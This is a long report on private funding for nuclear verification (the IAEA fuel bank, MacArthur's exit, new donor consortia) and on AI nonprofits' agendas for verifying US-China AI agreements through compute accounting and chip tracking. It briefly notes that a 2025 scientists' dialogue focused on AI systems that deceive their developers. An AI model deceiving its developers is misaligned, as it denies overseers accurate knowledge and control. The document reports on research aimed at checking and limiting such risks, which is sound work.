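The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, began in 2006 with a MacArthur Foundation grant to Princeton. Von Hippel was one of its first leaders. The panel publishes estimates of how much highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium each country has, and updates them as new information appears. Some of these estimates are very uncertain because several nuclear-armed states keep their military stocks secret.

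Such figures could matter for the next step after Menzingen. Podvig suggested that once a country had moved its weapons into a few depots, it could declare the total amount of fissile material inside and account for it as it dismantled the warheads, without ever showing one to an inspector. Other governments would want an estimate to compare with the declaration, and many have no intelligence agency capable of producing one. The panel also keeps an online library of documents. When Glaser and colleagues cited a 2001 Energy Department survey of verification technology, they linked to the panel's copy.

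## What foundation money bought, and what happened when it was withdrawn

Private donors paid for NRDC's seismometers in Kazakhstan, helped start the Princeton research and have supported VERTIC at times. Three other cases better show what such money can do and what happens when it runs out. Ted Turner founded NTI with a pledge that he could not pay in full. Warren Buffett offered to pay a third of the cost of an international reserve of reactor fuel if governments paid the rest. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear work, left the field.

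### Ted Turner's shares

In 2001 Turner, the founder of CNN, promised NTI $50 million a year for five years. Nunn and Charles Curtis, a former deputy energy secretary, had first led a feasibility study, according to the Belfer Center's *Turner and Nunn Take on Nuclear Threat*.

Turner planned to fund NTI with shares of AOL Time Warner, which owned CNN. By October 2002 the shares had lost nearly 80% of their value, and AccessWDUN (2002), a news site in Georgia, described NTI as "strapped for cash". Shares once worth $250 million would by then have raised only about $50 million. Turner's whole stake in the company fell from $7.2 billion to $1.9 billion in two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ted Turner to Resign AOL Post*. AccessWDUN also reported that the last $500 million of his larger pledge to United Nations causes would now take another decade instead of five years.

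Turner had paid NTI roughly $70 million by about 2008, according to *Ted Turner's plans include goading other donors to join his campaign*, an article on his website. That was less than a third of the maximum he had pledged.

The shortfall made NTI look for other donors. "Up until now, we have basically been using Ted's money," Nunn said in October 2002, when Buffett agreed to support the organization. Nunn hoped Buffett's name would attract more donors. The businessman J. B. Fuqua later gave $1 million, according to NTI. It is unclear which projects NTI cancelled or delayed in the meantime.

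Buffett became an adviser to NTI and told Nunn not to hesitate to bring him "a big idea". He had worried about nuclear weapons since he was a boy, so he might have joined even if Turner's shares had kept their value, but NTI would have had much less reason to seek him out.

### Buffett's offer

Most nuclear power plants run on low-enriched uranium. A country that fears losing its foreign supply may decide to enrich uranium itself, using technology that can also produce material for a bomb. An international reserve, or fuel bank, would give such a country less reason to build its own enrichment plant. Experts had discussed shared fuel facilities for decades. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had promoted them since 2003, but governments had not acted.

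The IAEA's low-enriched uranium (LEU) bank is the clearest test of what a private donor can get governments to do by attaching conditions to a gift, although it was not verification research. NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), the organization's own history of the project, gives an estimated cost of $150 million for three reloads of a large reactor and related costs. Nunn suggested that governments match Buffett's money one to one. Buffett insisted on two to one because he wanted them to do more than express support. He also set a two-year limit so that his money and any early pledges would not sit idle indefinitely.

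On 19 September 2006 Nunn announced the offer in Vienna. NTI would contribute $50 million if one or more of the IAEA's member states added $100 million and the agency took the steps needed to approve the reserve. The main pledges were:

| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Buffett, through NTI | September 2006 | $50 million |
| United States | December 2007 | $50 million (later $49.54 million) |
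| Norway | February 2008 | $5 million |
| United Arab Emirates | August 2008 | $10 million |
| European Union | December 2008 | up to €24.4 million |
| Kuwait | March 2009 | $10 million |

NTI's timeline dates the American commitment to December 2008, a year later than its main text does. The earlier date may refer to a promise and the later one to a formal commitment.

Even on the earlier date, governments had pledged only $65 million when the two years ran out. Buffett agreed to three one-year extensions, provided NTI's staff could show progress. Kuwait's pledge met the financial condition, and Kazakhstan later added $400,000.

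The IAEA's board was harder to persuade. Some governments suspected that the bank was part of a plan to take away their right to enrich uranium. The agency's staff answered with a long document explaining that countries using the bank would keep this right. Some governments also found it awkward that a private group had proposed the project. Curtis and Corey Hinderstein had passes to the boardroom, but they listened to the vote from an empty office in the same building. On 3 December 2010, 28 of the 35 members voted in favour, six abstained and one was absent.

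Kazakhstan, the only country that offered to host the bank, spent years negotiating with the IAEA over matters such as safety and security standards. Nunn urged both sides to finish in a July 2014 article for *The New York Times*, and they signed in August 2015. NTI's *Sam Nunn Lauds Kazakhstan's Commitment to Nonproliferation* quotes Buffett's message to the ceremony, in which he called himself a patient investor but reminded the decision-makers that he was 84.

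The first 32 cylinders of uranium reached the Kazakh site in October 2019. The second and final delivery followed on 10 December (Dalton 2019, *IAEA LEU Bank / Final Shipment Arrives At Agency's Kazakhstan Facility*). The Times of Central Asia reported that the $150 million should also cover the bank's costs for 20 years.

It took 13 years to get from offer to delivery. Raising the money took two and a half years, winning the board's approval nearly two more, agreeing on a site almost five, and building and filling the store another four.

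Buffett was only partly responsible for the fuel bank. The head of the IAEA already wanted such a reserve, and the dispute over Iran's enrichment programme had made the subject urgent. Norway's representative on the board recalled that contributing was "not a difficult decision". Still, decades of discussion had not produced a fuel bank, and the first government pledge came 15 months after Buffett made his offer, which had a deadline. The conditions on his money seem to have led governments that already approved of the idea to pay for it.

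It is harder to say whether the bank has stopped any country from enriching uranium. Its designers would count it as a success even if no country ever used it, so a failure would be difficult to recognise. The United Arab Emirates has ruled out enrichment, but it said that this policy led it to contribute to the bank.

### Why no similar offer could buy access to warheads

Because reactor fuel is for sale, NTI could estimate a price, divide it between donors and know when the governments had paid their share. The IAEA was legally able and willing to own the uranium, and nobody had to reveal secrets. NTI also let the agency decide where to keep the uranium and who could use it, which made the gift easier to accept.

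A donation cannot buy access to a warhead, because it does not remove a government's need for secrecy or its duties under the NPT. It would also be tiny compared with what these governments already spend. *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new 'arms race'* (2026), an AFP report, cites a campaign group's estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states spent nearly $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025. Buffett's $50 million would have covered less than four hours of that spending.

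In 1989 NRDC could buy the detectors it took aboard the *Slava*, but only Velikhov, who had influence with Gorbachev, could get it a warhead to measure. The fuel bank had a milder version of the same problem. Its slowest stage was getting a government to agree on how an international agency would keep nuclear material on its territory, and more money from Buffett would not have sped that up much.

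A conditional offer might work for equipment and sites that inspectors need but that hold no secrets, such as a shared test site with mock weapons or the standard warhead container that NTI proposed in 2014. A donor could offer a third of the cost and set a deadline. A weapons laboratory would still have to confirm whether the container suited its warheads, so the donor would need a willing partner there, as NTI had at the IAEA.

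### MacArthur's bet on fissile material

The Chicago-based MacArthur Foundation funded organizations and researchers more than physical objects. It gave $460 million over three decades to strengthen nuclear security, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. Michael Krepon, an arms control expert at the Stimson Center in Washington, credited MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation with sustaining a community of academics, activists and policy specialists (Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*).

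In 2015 MacArthur reorganized much of its giving into "big bets", large programmes with a time limit and an ambitious goal. The nuclear programme aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium usable in weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. Its interim goals were a stronger and more stable system of nuclear treaties and institutions by 2025, and a negotiated agreement on the material by 2030.

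MacArthur gave about $15 million a year to nuclear work between 2014 and 2020, according to Alexandra Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022). Toma put all private giving on nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, so MacArthur's share was just under a third. She had worked at the Peace and Security Funders Group, a donor network that keeps a database of grants.

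The Chronicle of Philanthropy opinion article *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger* put MacArthur's share in a single recent year at nearly 60%. Both figures could be right, because other donors were leaving or giving less. The Manifold forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists annual totals from the same database. They fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. MacArthur's usual $15 million would have been 18% of the first total and 55% of the last. The totals may somewhat exaggerate the drop, since donors can be slow to report their grants.

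Other foundations had stopped funding nuclear work before MacArthur did. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, which helped fund NRDC's seismic stations, had dissolved. The Hewlett Foundation ran a nuclear programme from 2008 and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). That programme also had a time limit from the start.

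### What the evaluation found

MacArthur hired ORS Impact, a consultancy that evaluates foundations' programmes, to follow the big bet from November 2017. The consultancy's main report, *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), covers 228 grants to 88 organizations, totalling $100.8 million.

The evaluators found real but mostly small achievements. Grantees had contributed to the closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and to an American decision to fund research on powering naval submarines with low-enriched uranium. They had also helped Japan explore ways to deal with its excess plutonium and helped Finland explore ways to store nuclear material long term. Their meetings had kept communication channels open between rival governments while official relations got worse.

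ORS Impact called much of the work on treaties and institutions "palliative", meaning that it slowed a decline without reversing it. During the programme the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the nuclear deal with Iran and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights. Grantees could reach congressional staff and people in government departments but had trouble influencing the top of the Trump administration. Global talks on ending the production of weapon material had stalled, and ORS Impact doubted that grantees could do much about the causes. It saw no clear "line of sight" from the grants to the goals for 2025 and 2030.

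The report also criticized MacArthur's own plan. In 2017 the foundation had responded to Trump's election by spending more on protecting existing treaties, but it had not significantly changed its methods or the results it expected. The evaluators thought the missing link between advice to officials and a global agreement might be a flaw in the plan, as well as a result of bad political conditions.

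### The exit

The MacArthur Foundation decided at the end of 2020 to stop its nuclear grants, according to the foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It announced the change in February 2021 and set aside about $30 million for a last round of grants, which it called the capstone.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) describes how the foundation divided nearly $26 million of this. Ten established organizations received $12.8 million in flexible support. Another $5.5 million went to bringing new people into the field, $4.3 million to research questioning nuclear deterrence, and $3.1 million to the security risks of expanding nuclear power as a response to climate change. None of the four categories was about verification, although some of the established organizations may have spent part of their money on it.

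All ten of those organizations tried to replace MacArthur's money, and nearly half had replaced at least some of it by 2024. Most still worried whether they could keep working as before. A couple thought they or the whole field were in crisis, and a couple felt confident.

The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* describes one group that had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff and relied on MacArthur for $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget. The MacArthur money was general support, which a group can spend on rent, salaries or an unexpected crisis. Project grants rarely allow that, so a project grant of the same size would not fully replace it.

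MacArthur closed several of its other big bets at about the same time. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy that the nuclear field was having the hardest time because it had so few other donors (*After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding*). MacArthur's exit from the nuclear field may have undone some of what its last grants paid for. A few grantees told the 2024 evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

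### Was it the right decision?

MacArthur had some good arguments for leaving. Its managing director, Valerie Chang, explained in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that the foundation had said from the start that its big bets would end, and that each one had a review halfway through. MacArthur set goals that it could fail to meet, paid outsiders to check its progress, published their discouraging findings and acted on them. Few donors do all of this. It also gave grantees about three years to adjust, with twice its usual annual budget to spread over that period.

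Toma regretted MacArthur's exit, but she also wrote that some funders keep groups on "philanthropic life-support" for years, giving them enough money to survive but not enough to do their work well. She thought MacArthur's departure might push some groups to merge or close, and give new donors a chance to reshape the field.

The main criticism is that the evaluation could not show that nuclear work in general is a poor use of money. The MacArthur Foundation itself said that the report's purpose was to judge the strategy against the strategy's own deadlines, and that the report was one of several things its board considered. A strategy that cannot deliver a global agreement by 2030 may need a more modest goal.

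The deadlines also suited this field badly. The experts who began working on how to monitor a test ban in 1976 had no treaty after five years, or even after 15. An evaluator looking for a clear path to a treaty in 1981 would probably have recommended closing that group too. Slowing a decline can be worth paying for if it keeps people and ideas available until politics improves.

On balance, the evidence supported ending MacArthur's big bet but not leaving the field, especially since the foundation knew how few donors would remain. It could not have known that Russia would invade Ukraine a year after the announcement, but when it decided, New START was already close to expiring and its own evaluators had warned that the treaty system was considerably weaker than in 2015.

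Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", but there is no good measure of how many experts have left. The capstone evaluation suggests a less severe outcome, with most groups surviving but unsure how long they could continue.

### Foundations and governments compared

No published total seems to exist for government spending on verification research, but individual grants give some idea of its scale. In December 2025 the NNSA (2025) renewed a grant of $25 million over five years to a group of nine universities and six national laboratories led by the University of California, Berkeley. In 2026 it offered another award of up to $25 million for university research on nuclear forensics, which traces where nuclear material came from (NNSA's *Consortium for Nuclear Forensics*). Only part of this work bears on arms control, and the weapons laboratories have their own budgets.

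The first of these grants is worth $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give the entire field. Foundations spend most of their nuclear money on policy analysis, meetings and training, and little on instruments. They cannot replace governments as funders of laboratory work, but they can pay for a first attempt, as private donors did at Princeton before the NNSA took over most of the cost. They can also pay people to make arguments that no ministry would commission, and MacArthur's absence probably matters most there.

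### New donors in 2025 and 2026

Toma expected the gap after 2023 to be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, planned to give around $10 million a year. The Carnegie Corporation is now the field's largest philanthropic funder. By its own count, it has made more than 600 grants worth over $160 million in four decades (Carnegie Corporation of New York).

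In April 2025 Carnegie launched a consortium with $10.2 million to spend over two years. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) named Longview, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge as the other backers, along with an anonymous donor. Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation joined in January 2026.

Each consortium member reviews the applications and decides for itself what to fund, but a proposal that several members like can attract matching money. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming relevance*, by Persbo and Conor Seyle, welcomed the arrangement as a way to counter the decline in funding. Both had an interest in its success, since Seyle was a senior manager at PAX sapiens. Unlike Buffett, who used matching to make governments pay, the consortium uses it to attract other private donors.

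The consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications. It chose 12 and gave them a total of $5.44 million, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* valued the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the grants covered about 8% of that amount.

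Two of the 12 awards went to verification or monitoring. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $600,000 to study how to verify the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. VERTIC received $473,500 to estimate the size of China's nuclear programme from open sources. Neither project dealt with warhead authentication. The two awards made up about a fifth of the money, and most of the others were for research or dialogue on crises, escalation and deterrence.

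On the same day, Carnegie announced another $8.2 million of its own for 20 organizations (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026)). The two announcements total $13.6 million, slightly less than MacArthur alone used to give in an average year. Longview and others also make separate grants, so this total is incomplete, but it suggests that private funding has only partly recovered.

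Verification may be getting a slightly larger share of this smaller total. It had no category of its own in MacArthur's last grants, but the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) made verification and monitoring one of three focus areas. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over three years for work such as feasibility studies and technical prototypes. They had to explain why more transparency would reduce nuclear risk rather than increase it. This requirement is reasonable because better data on an opponent's missiles could also help someone target them.

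The call's other terms suit short projects better than permanent institutions. Applicants must name the officials they hope to influence and describe how those officials will behave differently, which is difficult for research that a treaty might need in 15 years. Overheads cannot exceed 15% of a grant, so an organization must still cover most of its rent and administrative costs from other sources. The consortium expected to announce its decisions in late autumn or winter 2026.

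## AI nonprofits that write verification agendas and convene American and Chinese experts

Since 2023, nonprofits have begun to do for artificial intelligence some of what VERTIC and NTI did for nuclear weapons. Some publish verification agendas, which list the methods and open problems that researchers must work out before anyone could check an agreement. Others bring American and Chinese experts together. They have started unusually early, because the United States and China have no agreement limiting AI and are not known to be negotiating one.

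### What a country would have to prove

Developers train an AI model by running calculations on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to set its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running the finished model for its users. Researchers call the chips and data centres that do both "compute". Most ideas for verification start with compute because it is physical. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but advanced chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and they fill large buildings that draw a lot of power.

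An agreement might require a country to prove where its chips are, how much compute a training run used, or which model is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), one of the first detailed agendas, is organised around roughly these three claims.

They described two ways to locate chips. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stay there. Alternatively, a chip can reply to messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts the key and replies from elsewhere.

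To limit training, an agreement could set a maximum number of arithmetic operations, which researchers call FLOP. Inspectors could then use "compute accounting". The operator of a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets inspectors check the register, and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a banned training run. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly half the usual peak speed of Nvidia's H100. A run at the limit would need

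10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 556,000 chip-hours

A data centre with 5,000 such chips has 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. To rule out a banned run that month, its operator would have to account for about 85% of those hours. A cheat could still complete a banned run by combining unexplained hours from several months or sites.

The third claim matters for safety tests, since a good result means little if the company then releases a different model. Some chips can run code that both sides have approved without revealing the model to the tester. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough to withstand a determined government. They also thought the tests were immature, so inspectors could test the right model and still learn little about its dangers.

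### Four agendas

Scher and Thiergart wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit funded by donations. They reviewed earlier research, talked to experts, and roughly estimated how feasible each verification method was. They assumed that governments badly wanted an agreement and that any cheating would come from well-funded, skilled states.

Their main finding was that most methods would need years of development, but letting inspectors into data centres could often replace technology. One promising method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions mostly send out text. If inspectors restrict the connections out of each group of, say, 128 chips, the group can still serve users but cannot efficiently join a large training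 run. The inspectors would need to visit the site but would not have to see any code.

A year later, four MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies had already released some models in 2025 whose training exceeded the higher limit.

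The draft would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but about two weeks to reach 10²². The rule would therefore guard well against a banned training run but poorly against a smaller one that should have been monitored.

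Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the draft also restricts some research. This seems the hardest part to verify, because a few people can work on an algorithm without using many chips. The MIRI team thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that they lacked the political will to do so.

Like NRDC in the 1980s, MIRI already wants the agreement whose verification it studies. This gives it a motive to find verification feasible, although both documents openly describe the difficulties.

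The other two agendas came out in July 2025. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) wrote one of them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mainly at RAND, a nonprofit research institute that does most of its work for the US government. They interviewed 18 experts and considered only uses of thousands of chips over several months. They split the problem into checking that a country's declared uses of compute follow the rules and checking that it has no undeclared ones.

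They proposed six "layers" of verification. The first uses security features inside the chips, the second uses devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and the third uses sensors that measure things like electricity consumption. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower protections, staff interviews, and espionage.

Each layer could in principle expose a violation without the others. This is a more forgiving design than the 14 steps of warhead dismantlement, where one broken step can undo the rest. If each of the six layers missed half of all violations, and they were completely independent, the chance that all of them missed a particular one would be

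0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

The whistleblower programme and the interviews would not be completely independent in practice, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence would defeat both.

The RAND agenda also has the most specific list of unsolved problems. Engineers need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. They need to determine from intercepted data whether a group of chips did only what its owner declared, and to detect code designed to fool that check. They also need server cases that reveal tampering. The British and Norwegian designers of the information barrier faced the first problem with a much simpler device and did not fully solve it.

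The fourth agenda, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, came from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It has the clearest link to traditional arms control because its 27 authors include specialists from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed a worst case in which developers could train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improved quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies used AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. In that case, they judged, countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but might be able to after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI-enabled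 weapons would still be very hard to verify by then.

| Agenda | What should come first | How long it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Secure processors attached to chips, trusted data centres, tracking of chips, protection of model weights | Under two years to design and test one kind of processor, years for most methods |
| Scher and colleagues | Locating existing chips and giving inspectors physical access to them | Could start immediately, with on-chip devices later |
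| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes and interviews, then research, pilots and attempts to break the hardware | Little preparation for the first two, "significant progress" needed on hardware |
| Harack and colleagues | Verification hardware in data centres and one data centre that both sides trust | A few years of serious effort |

The agendas of Scher and Thiergart, RAND and Oxford all include a small data centre that both sides trust. It would re-run samples of a country's declared work and compare the results, without showing the contents to the other side. A nonprofit could design and perhaps build one, but the two governments would not trust it until they had both examined it.

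The agreement between the agendas is less impressive because the same people worked on several of them. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report. Miles Brundage, who runs a nonprofit for auditing AI companies, helped write the Oxford and RAND reports. Scher and Thiergart also drew on Baker's work before he published it.

Technical researchers have started to use the agendas. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning paper, cites three major works as setting out the field's open problems and addresses two subgoals with the same labels as in the RAND report. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of MIRI sketched a complete system for existing chips and asked engineers and diplomats to point out its flaws.

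AI nonprofits can also do more verification research themselves than nuclear nonprofits could. NRDC needed Velikhov's help to get near a warhead, but anyone with enough money can buy or rent AI chips, and several groups are now testing equipment on them. These groups still need permission to enter the data centres where companies train their best models.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

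The best-known meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. Others followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. Each meeting produced a joint statement.

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped organise the first meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now hosts the series. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

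The meetings are Track II, but the signatories include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and staff of a Chinese government research academy. Researchers or executives from Anthropic, Zhipu AI and ByteDance have each signed at least one statement. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials, but the organisers reported no commitments. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* says that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but mentions no similar session with the American government. Cochran also found it easier to reach decision-makers in Moscow than in Washington.

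Verification became a main subject at the IDAIS meeting in Venice in September 2024. The meeting's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds", with contributions from governments, philanthropists and companies. The funds were to grow to a significant fraction of world spending on AI research and development. They would pay for basic safety research and for ways to check a developer's test results without exposing its secrets. Later, governments could use the same methods to check each other's declarations of large training runs. The scientists wanted people from several countries to develop the methods and try to break them, so that no country had to trust equipment designed by another.

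This goes further than anything the nuclear nonprofits proposed, because it would tie verification spending to the size of the industry. The Safe AI Forum's own fundraising is far from that scale. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that works with it. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026. These grants total about $1.6 million, similar to VERTIC's income in a single year.

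The 2025 Shanghai meeting focused on AI systems that deceive their developers. The scientists asked the international community to agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines", actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. The comparison is flattering, and Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting. The formats are similar, but Pugwash had decades to build its influence.

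### A joint paper with Chinese authors

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by 12 American, Chinese and European authors. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) studied past cooperation between the two countries and asked how general goals for AI could become specific claims that someone can check. For example, the goal "develop AI responsibly" could become the claim "we ran this test on this model before releasing it".

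They described three complementary approaches, which they called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The first seems to rely roughly on human inspection and auditing, the second on technical evidence that a computation happened as declared, and the third on controls in chips and data centres. If so, the three approaches largely overlap with RAND's six layers but are described in terms less tied to one country's hardware.

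The paper also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) laid some of the groundwork by including verification among the subjects on which rivals might work together. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both that paper and the 2026 one. Verification research suits cooperation fairly well because it does not necessarily help either side build a more powerful model. But a researcher looking for ways to cheat the verification equipment may also learn how to break into the other side's data centres.

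Shih and colleagues wrote that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept would take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. The paper's list of authors is probably its most important feature, because China was only an observer in NTI's partnership and soon left, and VERTIC's talks with Chinese experts led to no known joint study.

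Some Chinese scholars outside the project want similar work. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre, Dong urged Chinese, American and other scientists to work out how independent checks could protect trade secrets and model weights. None of this commits the Chinese government, but Chinese officials would more easily accept a method that their own experts had helped design.

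### Lessons from nuclear history

Mauricio Baker, the RAND report's lead author, had studied nuclear verification in 2023. He concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI chips could become about as manageable as the problems nuclear inspectors had already dealt with. That preparation would include methods for checking chips without exposing secrets, and a small, incomplete verification system that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to.

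Harack and colleagues wrote that new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War widened the range of possible agreements and eventually helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Scher and Thiergart also thought that good verification could help bring about a treaty. This is plausible, but the nuclear test ban is less encouraging, since it came almost thirty years after seismologists could verify it.

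*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons help their members with peaceful technology, which gives countries a reason to join. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on similar precedents but warns that each analogy has significant limitations. Its examples of bodies that share benefits include the IAEA's fuel bank, which Buffett's conditional offer helped create.

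Daley (2026) makes the most sceptical use of this history in *Proving the Negative*. He begins with the test ban negotiations of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and no seismologist had calculated either.

Daley then imagined an American-Chinese agreement to declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips and ask for managed access when something looked wrong. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's large training runs without stopping anyone from training a model.

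His first concern, drawn from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's research on why arms control is rare, was that information that proves compliance can also help an adversary. His central claim was that in AI such problems make each other worse. For example, inspectors might receive detailed records of a data centre's power use. As their AI tools improve, they can detect more violations from these records but also infer more about how the company trains its models. The company responds by supplying less detail, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access.

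This is a useful correction to the agendas, which mostly present better technology as making agreement easier. Nuclear inspectors had a milder version of the problem, because the secrets of an old warhead design do not change every few months. Daley also saw a limit to the comparison, because some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting that neither could win. A country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has little reason to give its rival any warning.

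### Would either government let inspectors in?

The obvious objection to all these plans is that neither Washington nor Beijing would allow the other's inspectors into its most important data centres. Vice President Vance has said that he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause as well. Verification could in principle address that concern, but only if both governments allowed it. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), by a specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now.

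Inspectors may not need to see much. Lawfare described cryptographic methods that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, while revealing only the result. The Princeton physicists tried something similar with warheads, but it is easier with computers because the secret is already a set of numbers.

The reply is only partly convincing, because somebody still has to check that the proof comes from the right chips and that there are no other chips. The MIRI draft treaty would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips at first and move to devices later. The methods that a suspicious government would accept most easily are therefore the least ready. Whistleblowers and espionage don't need the other side's permission, but Harack and colleagues thought that a country could learn little about the details of its rival's computations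 without cooperation.

Hidden data centres are another weak point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a secret facility becomes detectable at the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, but the estimate is based on a single analysis, and the paper says deliberate concealment needs more study. It also says that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical ones do.

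A government can reverse a refusal within months when its leader wants something else more, as the Soviet Union did when it let NRDC's team into Kazakhstan. No device brought about that change, and nonprofits had little control over it.

### Research ahead of demand

A second objection is that no government is asking the question the agendas address. Sheehan proposed a more modest approach he called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, and the two would exchange warnings and methods for testing dangerous capabilities. Binding agreements would be a bonus. He thought that talking with the other side could tell officials a good deal about whether it had thought seriously about a risk. Such conversations provide much weaker evidence than inspections, but officials can have them now.

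Supporters of the agendas have three main answers. Baker and colleagues argued that a shock could create demand quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Like Hibbs's similar case for nuclear research, this is a good argument for having some methods ready. It is a weaker argument for detailed plans for one treaty, because the right methods will probably depend on the treaty's terms, as Britain and Norway found with warheads.

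Some of the tools are already in demand because the US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips and wants to know where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) described checks on the location, owner and use of exported chips that the government could introduce in about a year, and noted that these could also help to monitor a future agreement. Baker and colleagues added that the United States might allow more exports if it could verify how customers used the chips. But China may distrust equipment that the United States first introduced to enforce controls aimed at China.

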